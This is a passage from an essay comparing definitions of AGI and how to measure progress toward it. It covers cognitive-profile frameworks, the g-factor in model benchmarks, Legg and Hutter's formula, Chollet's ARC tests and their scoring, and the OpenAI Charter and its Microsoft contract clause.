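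Google DeepMind's framework, set out in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori, Legg and colleagues, 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties and gives no total score. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and suppressing impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

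The list overlaps with that of Hendrycks and colleagues, but its separate domains include learning, attention and metacognition rather than mathematics and reading. Metacognition is close to what Herd calls reflection. Burnell and colleagues also don't count speed as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though they still want to measure it. Not treating speed as a faculty seems an improvement, because in the AGI Score, quick reactions and skill with a mouse pointer are part of a domain that counts for as much as reasoning.

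Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system in three stages. First, the system does a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so developers can't train on them, and outsiders should check the tasks and the results. Second, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the evaluators work out what percentage of the people the system beats in each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile, showing the uncertainty in each.

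The main addition is the human sample. "A well-educated adult" could be many different people, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point because people differ so much in ability, culture, schooling and access to tools. Burnell and colleagues would use a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. This allows a definite claim, such as that a system is at the 60th percentile of these people on these tasks, though it doesn't show that this is the only right group to compare with.

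It also shows how demanding "human-level in everything" would be. Burnell and colleagues describe one possible profile in which a system beats the median person in all ten faculties. If the faculties varied independently, only one adult in 1,024 would do that. Human abilities are somewhat correlated, so the real share must be higher, but most people would still fail. A person who is poor at arithmetic or bad with faces is still generally intelligent, which suggests that the standard is better for finding gaps in a machine than for deciding whether it has general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues use it mainly to find gaps. They say that a system that lags behind people in any faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence, but they don't name a percentile at which a system becomes AGI.

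The framework includes no results for actual systems. It profiles three hypothetical ones, because good tests don't yet exist for metacognition, attention, learning or social cognition. These include several of the faculties that people most often say LLMs lack. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build good tests for them. So far, Hendrycks and colleagues have reported scores, but without a matched human sample for comparison. Google DeepMind plans to test a human sample but hasn't yet reported any scores.

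### Do the tests measure the same thing in a machine?

A person with a large vocabulary has usually learned words quickly over many years, so a vocabulary test partly measures how well they learn. An LLM acquired its vocabulary from trillions of tokens of text, so its score is little evidence of how quickly it could learn a new word. Tests designed for people rely on many such connections, which may not hold in machines. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, goes further and argues that a high score shows skill, which a system can gain from enough training data, rather than intelligence.

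*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes between uses of CHC theory. Using it as a checklist, to keep a battery of tests from consisting of one familiar kind of task, requires no assumption about how machines work. Calling the results "reasoning ability" or "memory" in the psychologists' sense, or using them to predict what a system will do elsewhere, requires evidence from AI systems, because the correlations behind CHC theory come from people. The paper mentions one case in which ranking language models by questionnaires designed for humans failed to reproduce their ranking by actual behaviour. For sexism and racism, the two rankings were opposite. Those questionnaires tested attitudes, though, and tests of ability may well do better.

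Dhar and colleagues report a similar mismatch for ability. Models that did better on the ARC puzzles didn't reliably give answers people preferred or do better at practical tasks such as extracting names from documents. But people can prefer an answer for its tone, so the comparison with preferences doesn't show that the puzzles measure nothing.

Hendrycks and colleagues have a good reply, at least for the checklist. A system that can't recall an address from earlier in the day lacks that ability, whether or not its abilities are organised like a person's. Failures on simple tests are therefore informative by themselves, but passes are harder to interpret because people may assume the system also has whatever usually accompanies the ability in humans.

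*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tests whether AI abilities are correlated as human ones are. Psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean a correlation between abilities, not the number of abilities. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single factor, *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in scores. Krakauer treated AI models as the people taking the tests and public benchmarks as the tests, using 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 42% of the possible scores were available.

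The method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted combination of test scores, called the first component, that captures the most variation between models. If it captures nearly all the variation, the models differ mainly in how good they are overall. Among the eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, averaging 0.82. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, the first component captured 90% of the variation, far more than *g* does in people.

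Krakauer then divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis within each period on four of the benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Share of variation in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The fall came when developers began to release reasoning models such as o1. Krakauer suggests that a second factor then appeared, separating hard problems where a long search helps from those where broad knowledge helps. The first component was 15 times as large as the next one in the second period, but only 1.8 times as large in the last period. If this is right, AI abilities became less unified as the models improved.

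The decline may not be real, however. The last figure rests on four models, and a single unusual one could change it considerably. Krakauer says the two-factor structure can't be confirmed statistically. Leading models had also come close to full marks on some of these benchmarks. Once they all score between 93% and 96%, the remaining differences are largely noise, which lowers the correlations even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before.

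The high figures have problems too. Later models tend to be better at everything, so mixing early and late models produces strong correlations almost automatically. The models also learned from much of the same text, and their developers were all trying to do well on the same benchmarks. An earlier and much larger study by Ilić and Gignac, which covered 591 models, found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation. They preferred to call it "achievement" rather than "intelligence" because it looked more like accumulated knowledge than an ability to solve new problems.

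A jagged profile is compatible with even a perfect general factor. Correlations describe how models differ from one another, so a test that every model fails contributes nothing to them. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage. Krakauer's core benchmarks are written tests that leave out vision, hearing and memory storage. So AI could have general intelligence in the psychologists' sense of correlated abilities while falling far short of AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it.

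### Tools that hide a deficit

Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. Their main example is a very large context window. If a programmer pastes in an entire codebase, the model will seem as familiar with the project as a long-time employee. But it has to reread everything in the next session, which takes a lot of computation, and the approach fails on jobs that depend on weeks of accumulated detail. Similarly, web search reduces how often a model makes things up, but doesn't make its own recall more reliable. They think such workarounds create a "brittle illusion" of generality.

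Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together, the parts may be impossible to separate, and a score for the bare model would give users little information about the product they have. Their framework assesses what a system can do, regardless of how, and defines memory as how well a system keeps track of information over time. A file of notes could therefore count as memory if it worked well enough, which Hendrycks and colleagues would probably regard as another contortion.

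Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that counting tool use as part of a system's ability is like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. If a test is meant to measure knowledge of history and the system looks up the answers, the test measures search instead. They require, at a minimum, that the people in the comparison get the same tools. This is fair, but it can raise the human standard enormously. A commenter on Todd's essay noted that a mathematician is far more capable with pencil and paper than without, and more capable again with mathematical software.

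Astra's scores on the puzzle games that came without rules show how large the effect can be for a machine. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the same weights scored 62.7% with standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. A critic can say that the lower score reveals a weakness in the model's memory. A defender can reply that the standard software kept discarding the model's reasoning, and that a person would also do badly if someone removed their notes after every move.

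Reporting both results seems best, and it would fit Hendrycks and colleagues' preference for a full profile. To check whether a tool has removed a deficit or only hidden it, evaluators can test the system on tasks slightly beyond what the tool was built for. For example, an assistant whose notes mention only freight might handle freight invoices correctly but fail on customs duty, which would reveal that a gap remains.

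### What a full score would leave out

Todd guessed that even a score of 100% wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities would be hard to turn into a benchmark. His list of what AI was still bad at in early 2026 includes organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and running a vending machine while someone attempts a scam. Short tests of planning and theory of mind cover parts of these jobs, but not managing the bathroom project for three weeks when the contractor stops answering the phone.

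Creativity is another candidate, but Burnell and colleagues left it off their list of faculties because people disagree about what makes a new idea good, especially when it resembles nothing before it. They do test some of its ingredients, such as mental flexibility and knowledge. They also left out a system's tendencies, such as its willingness to take risks, because they treat what a system tends to do as separate from what it can do.

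Autonomy is harder to set aside, since for Herd it is part of what makes AGI real. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues for naming a clear reference group and building on a century of test construction, but finds that the definition leaves unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough. An assistant could pass every test it is given and never notice on its own that last quarter's customs forms are missing. On a literal reading of the scoring rules, it would be AGI, because nothing in the ten domains requires it to start anything.

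Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this. They say that their score doesn't directly predict automation, and that they mean human-level AI, not AI that can do every job in the economy. They also admit that their examples are all in English and that equal weighting is only one reasonable choice. But they can point out that hard-to-test abilities usually depend on testable ones. Managing the bathroom contractor takes memory, planning and an understanding of other people, so a system with full marks in all of these could probably do the job.

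Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to practical performance. Dhar and colleagues doubt that any fixed list of tasks will stay representative. They compare it to designing a robot athlete for handball and badminton and then discovering that the customer also plays polo. Because Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, they can replace tests that become too easy. Adding an eleventh domain might correct a real omission, but to a developer whose system had just reached 100%, it would look like changing the standard after the system had met it.

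## Real AGI as efficient learning of unfamiliar tasks

Any fixed list of domains mostly tests what a system can already do. Some researchers think general intelligence is better understood as the ability to handle tasks nobody prepared the system for, like the polo match in Dhar and colleagues' example. On this view, a system could do well on every existing exam and still not be real AGI, because its scores might come from an enormous amount of practice.

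### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, later worked with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter on a mathematical definition of intelligence that would apply equally to people, animals and machines. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they reviewed existing definitions and distilled them into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

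$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. Each $\mu$ is an environment that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. $E$ is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, on a scale where the maximum is 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The sum, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the agent's universal intelligence.

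The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simple environments more weight. If the shortest program that simulates an environment is 10 bits long, the environment's weight is about one in a thousand; at 30 bits, it is about one in a billion. A chess computer earns nearly all the reward available in chess but almost none elsewhere, so its total is tiny. An agent isn't told which environment it is in, so to score well across all of them it has to learn this from its observations and rewards. Any reward it misses while learning lowers its score.

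Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. The weights also have the strange consequence that success at keeping an import firm's accounts would add almost nothing to an agent's score, because simulating those accounts, with all the firm's suppliers and customs rules, would take a very long program.

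Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$, partly because the sum has infinitely many terms but mainly because of $K$, the length of the shortest program that simulates an environment. To be sure that a program is the shortest, you would have to run every shorter one and check that none simulates the same environment. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones will eventually stop. $K$ also depends on the programming language, and changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents.

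Even as an ideal, the formula gives a score but no threshold above which an agent counts as real AGI. The score also doesn't depend on how the agent acquired its abilities. An agent whose designers had loaded it with strategies for every common environment would score at least as high as one that learned those strategies itself.

### Chollet's argument that practice can buy skill

François Chollet thinks efficient learning of unfamiliar tasks matters most. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks if they can use unlimited built-in knowledge or training, but that the system may still be hopeless at anything new. Skill is only the output of intelligence, so a measure of intelligence has to account for how much built-in knowledge and training the system needed to acquire the skill.

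*Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), from the IT company Cognizant, describes a good recent example. Cognizant trained a tiny model from scratch using only puzzles from Chollet's own test. Training and answering together took about four hours on one chip, and the model solved roughly 76% of a public set of those puzzles, matching the score of some language models many thousands of times its size. But it can't write a sentence or add up an invoice, and it solved only about 17% of a harder set of puzzles in the same format.

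Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks. This measure has to account for the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. Suppose two bookkeepers with the same background have to learn a new accounting program. One masters it in an afternoon and the other takes a month. They would do equally well on a test at the end of the month, but on Chollet's definition the first is more intelligent. If it turned out that the first had already used a nearly identical program, the comparison would no longer be fair.

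*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, but accepts that efficiency is at least one manifestation of intelligence. That seems right, because a person who learns slowly and remembers everything for decades has an ability that the definition doesn't obviously capture.

Chollet's formal definition uses the same mathematics of program length as Legg and Hutter's, so it can't be computed exactly either. His practical solution was to compare machines with people on tasks that need only knowledge both can be expected to have. This "core knowledge", as psychologists call it, includes the facts that objects persist, shapes can be symmetrical and some things act on purpose.

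### The ARC tests

ARC-AGI-1, the test that Chollet released in 2019, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some transformation, and has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. LLMs did very badly at this for years. According to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), by ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, scores rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, before OpenAI's o3, one of the first reasoning models, scored far higher. In March 2025 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but takes people about ten times as long per puzzle. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model, at 98.5% on the first test and 95.8% on the second.

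ARC Prize suspects that practice explains some of this. Developers can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successes, millions of times over. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a possible sign of such practice in the foundation's tests of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers and matched the numbers to the right colours, even though the instructions didn't mention ARC or which number stands for which colour.

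The third test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. Nobody explains what the objects are, what the keys do or what counts as winning. A model's instructions are essentially that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and that it should reply with an action. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and avoided using green to mean "go". Each game has several levels, which start easy and later require the player to combine what they have learned. Only 25 games are public. The other 110 are harder and rely mostly on different mechanics, so practice on the public games should help less with them.

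ARC Prize paid members of the public to play the games without preparation. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. So the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some ordinary people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all.

### How the games are scored

The score depends on the number of actions a system uses. Reasoning and tool use inside the system are free. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by their number of actions and takes the middle one as the human baseline, $h$. If the AI finishes the level in $a$ actions, and this is no fewer than $h$, its score for the level is

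$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Suppose the baseline is 20 actions and the AI uses 25. Then $h/a$ is 0.8, and the AI scores $0.8^2$, or 64%, for the level. If it used 40 actions, it would score 25%. Squaring the ratio lowers the scores of systems that find the answer by trying everything. An unfinished level scores zero, and ARC Prize stops a run once the AI has used five times the human median number of actions for the level. An AI that beats the baseline can score up to 115% for a level, but the score for a game is capped at 100%.

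Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first level has a weight of 1/15, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. If the AI gets its 64% on the fourth level, that level adds about 17 percentage points to its score for the game. The final result is the average of its scores over all games.

This is a simplified, practical version of Chollet's definition. The number of actions stands in for experience, and the restriction to core knowledge is meant to equalise priors. The calculation excludes the AI's computing costs and anything that happened during its training.

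### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model at the March release, with 0.50% under the scoring ARC Prize revised in April. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported the original top score as 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with the second-best human player as the baseline. Both scores were close to zero. A system that matched people on the first level of every five-level game and then stopped would score nearly 7%.

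The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78%, and Alberto noted in the newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that, on a simple extrapolation, the test would be saturated by the end of the year. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. According to ARC Prize's page on *Claude Opus 5*, the model also completed five public games that no model had beaten.

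GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and its score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a change of harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the two setups the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness. A game can last for hundreds of turns, and the harness sends the model a new request at each one, which helps explain why the difference is so large.

The Standard harness includes the model's notes in the next request but drops the hidden reasoning behind them, so the model retains only what it writes down. The Provider Adapter keeps the hidden reasoning between requests. The provider's software condenses the record when it becomes too long, a process called compaction. Neither harness gives the model advice about the games.

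OpenAI had already complained about the standard setup in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model had finished more than the first level under official conditions. With its reasoning retained, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the resulting score of 38.3% with the official 7.8%. That is nearly a fivefold increase, but OpenAI reported a tripling, so the two figures probably come from different sets of games.

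Chollet accepted much of the complaint. He ruled out any harness built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but considered general-purpose settings fair if every customer can use them. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies make comparisons harder, but thought this acceptable as long as the settings and costs are public.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

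| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Keeping earlier work seems to have mattered much more than thinking harder at each turn. On the runs that both harnesses solved, the adapter also used about half as many tokens.

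Astra's 62.7% is the figure to compare with other models' official scores, including GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW found that many reports, including its own, had instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which was obtained under a different condition. Only the 62.7% shows how well Astra selects what to write down. The 99.9% seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, though, since the human players could remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

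With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. Before the launch, ARC Prize thought AI systems might solve the games but would need much more exploration than people. It found instead that leading models tended either to fail at a game or, once they understood how it worked, to play about as efficiently as a person.

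People are still much cheaper. Astra's runs with the adapter cost more than 300 dollars per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about 13 dollars per game attempted, plus a small bonus for each one finished. Neither Legg and Hutter's formula nor ARC-AGI-3 accounts for cost, though it matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to use the system.

Other companies have since caught up. By late November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list doesn't specify the harness, but its entry for GPT-6 (99.95%) matches Astra's Provider Adapter result, so the later scores probably come from similar conditions. Many smaller models still fail. In October, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash got 94.5% and 78.1% on the two older tests but only 5.81% on the games, so in that model at least, skill at grid puzzles didn't carry over to working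 out a game's rules.

### Better learners or more practice?

A rise from 0.5% to 100% in eight months could mean that models became much better at learning, or that developers trained them on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize keeps most of the games secret, but the type of game has been public since March.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes some evidence for the second explanation. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though his tests can't establish what Anthropic did. ARC Prize attributed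 the ARC-AGI-3 gain to stronger logical reasoning. Both explanations could be true, and the Witness results aren't evidence about Astra or anything later.

Another reason to doubt the low scores in the spring is that the early models seem to have had trouble seeing the games as well as learning them. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes an experiment that recreated five of the public games in text, so that players read short strings instead of looking at a grid. The human advantage disappeared. A Gemini model took a median of 24 steps per level and people took 23, and on average the model was faster. The copies weren't exact, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial.

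ARC Prize disagrees that perception was the problem. A team at Duke University built a harness that raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game, which shows that the model could play through the ordinary interface. But the harness let the model run its own code on past frames, and that code may have handled some of the perception. More tellingly, the same harness left Opus 4.6 at 0% on another game. In the spring, at least, human help with one game didn't carry over to the next, which is the kind of narrow skill Chollet had warned about.

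### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

ARC Prize called Astra a step change and a major milestone. Its president, Greg Kamradt, praised "how efficiently it learns" in a statement that OpenAI published at the launch. But the foundation declined to endorse OpenAI's suggestion that AGI had arrived. It had said from the start that a perfect score on its games wouldn't prove AGI. Unlike the real world, the games have a narrow format, rules that never change at random, and a definite end. A system could also get a perfect score without continual learning, because nothing it learns has to last beyond the game.

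One objection is that the critics move the threshold whenever a system reaches it. ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 were each supposed to be hard for LLMs, and the foundation announced a harder test after each success. The foundation itself describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target".

This is only partly fair, because the definition has hardly moved since 2019. ARC Prize still defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and repeated this in its post on Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication. A few hundred games can show that a system falls short of "any skill", but not that it has reached it. On that reading, each test was a necessary condition for AGI, and passing one proves little. ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, where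 Astra was still 37 points short.

But the reply does identify a risk. If we always treat a system's failures as evidence that it isn't AGI, and its successes only as evidence that the test was flawed, no result could establish that AGI has arrived. Chollet set a stopping point in the 2024 post on o3, where he said AGI will be here when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This standard is demanding, since a single remaining weakness would rule out AGI, but it can be met. If ARC Prize tries for a year to build such a test and fails, Chollet should concede that AGI has arrived.

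The foundation's plans for its next tests don't fit this standard very well. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of ARC as "easy for humans, hard for AI". For the next generation, ARC Prize is considering tests of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and of open-ended innovation. Members of the public can't easily do either. If Chollet withheld the term AGI from a system because it failed at those, the threshold really would have moved from what ordinary people can do to what only a few can.

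### How much data models need

The scores leave out the experience a model gains in training, which is where models and people differ most. Developers train a leading model on roughly 10 trillion tokens of text, or about 7.5 trillion words. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for 20 years would take in about 220 million. By this rough estimate, the model's training text is tens of thousands of times as long. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, makes a similar comparison about learning to drive.

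The ratio overstates the difference in some ways. No person learns dozens of languages along with most of law, medicine and programming, and people also learn from years of seeing, touching and moving things, which a word count leaves out. People may also have built-in advantages. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) mentions the theory that children are born with a structure for acquiring language, and notes that such advantages are hard to weigh against experience when comparing two learners. The same problem applies to the tiny Cognizant model. Its designers built in the two-dimensional layout of the grids and trained it on altered copies of the puzzles, which helped it manage without trillions of words.

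Whether current systems are efficient learners depends largely on how one classifies their pre-training. If it counts as experience, they are extraordinarily inefficient, whatever their results on a game. If it counts as part of the starting point, as evolution does for people, then the relevant experience is the game itself, and there Astra needed only about half as many actions as the human baseline. Chollet's definition makes the second reading hard to defend, because it requires comparing systems with similar priors, and an infant starts with nothing like trillions of words of text. ARC-AGI-3 is designed to avoid this problem by making the training data useless, which works only if that data contains nothing much like the games.

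For prospective users, the more practical question is whether each new kind of work requires another round of expensive training. ARC Prize argued in the spring that reasoning models can automate a domain only if they already have enough knowledge of it and their developers can check answers exactly, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to domain knowledge in this way. Astra's success in unfamiliar games counts against the first condition but barely tests the second, because completing a level is an unmistakable sign of success. An import firm, by contrast, may not find out for months that it has been booking its freight charges wrongly.

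## Real AGI as doing most human work unsupervised

A firm hiring a bookkeeper cares more about whether the accounts will be right when nobody checks them than about how efficiently the candidate learns games. Several well-known definitions of AGI also judge a system by the work it can do. The most influential is in OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

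### What the Charter leaves open

"Most" could refer to occupations, tasks, hours or wages, and these can give different answers. A system that did all of a hospital's paperwork might handle most of the tasks on a list while most of the payroll still went to bedside staff. The answer also depends on whether physical work counts. OpenAI's Charter doesn't exclude it, but Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that compares nine definitions of AGI, guess that OpenAI didn't mean to include it, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

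"Work" is ambiguous because jobs change. Electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, and those people moved to jobs that calculators couldn't do. If "work" means the jobs of 2018, a system could meet the definition permanently. If it means whatever people are currently paid to do, jobs stop counting once they are automated, and the system must then be able to do most of the remaining work.

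The Charter doesn't specify how much supervision a system can need and still count as "highly autonomous." The firm's assistant might enter invoices for a month without help, or it might need the office manager to approve each one, and the Charter sets no cutoff between the two. It also doesn't specify whether a system must outperform average workers or the best ones, or whether doing better work at ten times the price counts as outperforming them.

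Morris and colleagues like the Charter's focus on results instead of inner workings, but they object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear economic value. They also think a definition based on economic value implies that someone has to deploy the system, even though law or custom might keep a capable system out of use. The second objection seems weaker, since a system can outperform people in a trial without replacing them.

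### AGI as a contract term

The vagueness of "AGI" became a commercial problem because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft depended on the term. In 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI*, OpenAI's nonprofit board would determine when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licences would not cover that system.

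This gave OpenAI a financial reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. The two companies seem to have looked for a definition that was easier to verify. Willison cites a December 2024 report by The Information that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI's systems would count as AGI only when they could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This threshold is a specific number, but it measures something quite different from the Charter's definition. A very popular chatbot might earn that much without doing anyone's job unsupervised, and a system that could do every job might earn much less if competitors offered similar ones cheaply.

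In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to have a panel of independent experts verify any declaration of AGI, instead of leaving the judgement to OpenAI alone. Under the terms in OpenAI (2025), OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to models and products through 2032 regardless. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* notes that the companies didn't disclose who would be on the panel or what criteria it would use. Both chief executives had also dismissed the concept that year. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman calling AGI "not a super useful term" and Microsoft's Satya Nadella describing self-declared AGI milestones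 as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

The trigger lasted six more months. Under the agreement OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from the wording that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that it was. So when OpenAI suggested in September that AGI had arrived or was about to, this apparently no longer affected what it owed Microsoft, because the deal now relied on dates instead of a definition of AGI.

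### Levels, and two stricter tests

In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed replacing the single threshold with levels, much as engineers grade self-driving cars. Their scheme is the predecessor of the cognitive profiles by Burnell and colleagues. A general system's level depends on how well it does most cognitive tasks. Except at the lowest level, the system is compared with people who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults.

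| Level | Standard | General systems placed there in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | None |

Morris and colleagues think the Competent level probably best matches many existing definitions of AGI, but they place the Charter's definition at the Exceptional level. They don't specify what share of tasks counts as "most", but they expect it to be very high but below 100%, since no person can do everything either.

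They rate autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool through a consultant, a collaborator and an expert to a fully autonomous agent. At the consultant stage, the import firm's manager might ask the assistant to summarise a supplier's contract. At the expert stage, the assistant would run the accounts while she gave feedback, and at the agent stage it would run them alone and consult her when necessary. Greater ability makes the later stages possible but doesn't require them, so a firm could still use an Expert AGI only as a tool, for example to check spelling. Under the Charter, by contrast, a system that lacks autonomy isn't AGI.

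*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, sets a higher bar than the Competent level. It requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Requiring "every" is much stricter than the Charter's "most", because a system that beat nearly all lawyers, accountants and engineers would still fail if it were only an average music teacher. The median expert surveyed gave a date of 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. Because the definitions differ, someone who expects the Charter's AGI in 2030 doesn't necessarily disagree with that forecast.

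Gary Marcus, the critic of LLMs who also helped write *A Definition of AGI*, prefers a list of specific achievements. Morris and colleagues discuss five tasks that he proposed in 2022. They doubted that passing all five would be enough for AGI, and one of them, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, needs a robot. The other four reappear in a longer list that Marcus used for a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, at the end of 2024:

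1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters and their motives.
2. Read a new mainstream novel and reliably answer similar questions, going beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
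5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert, without just gluing together existing libraries.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same condition.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same condition.
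10. Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that software can check.

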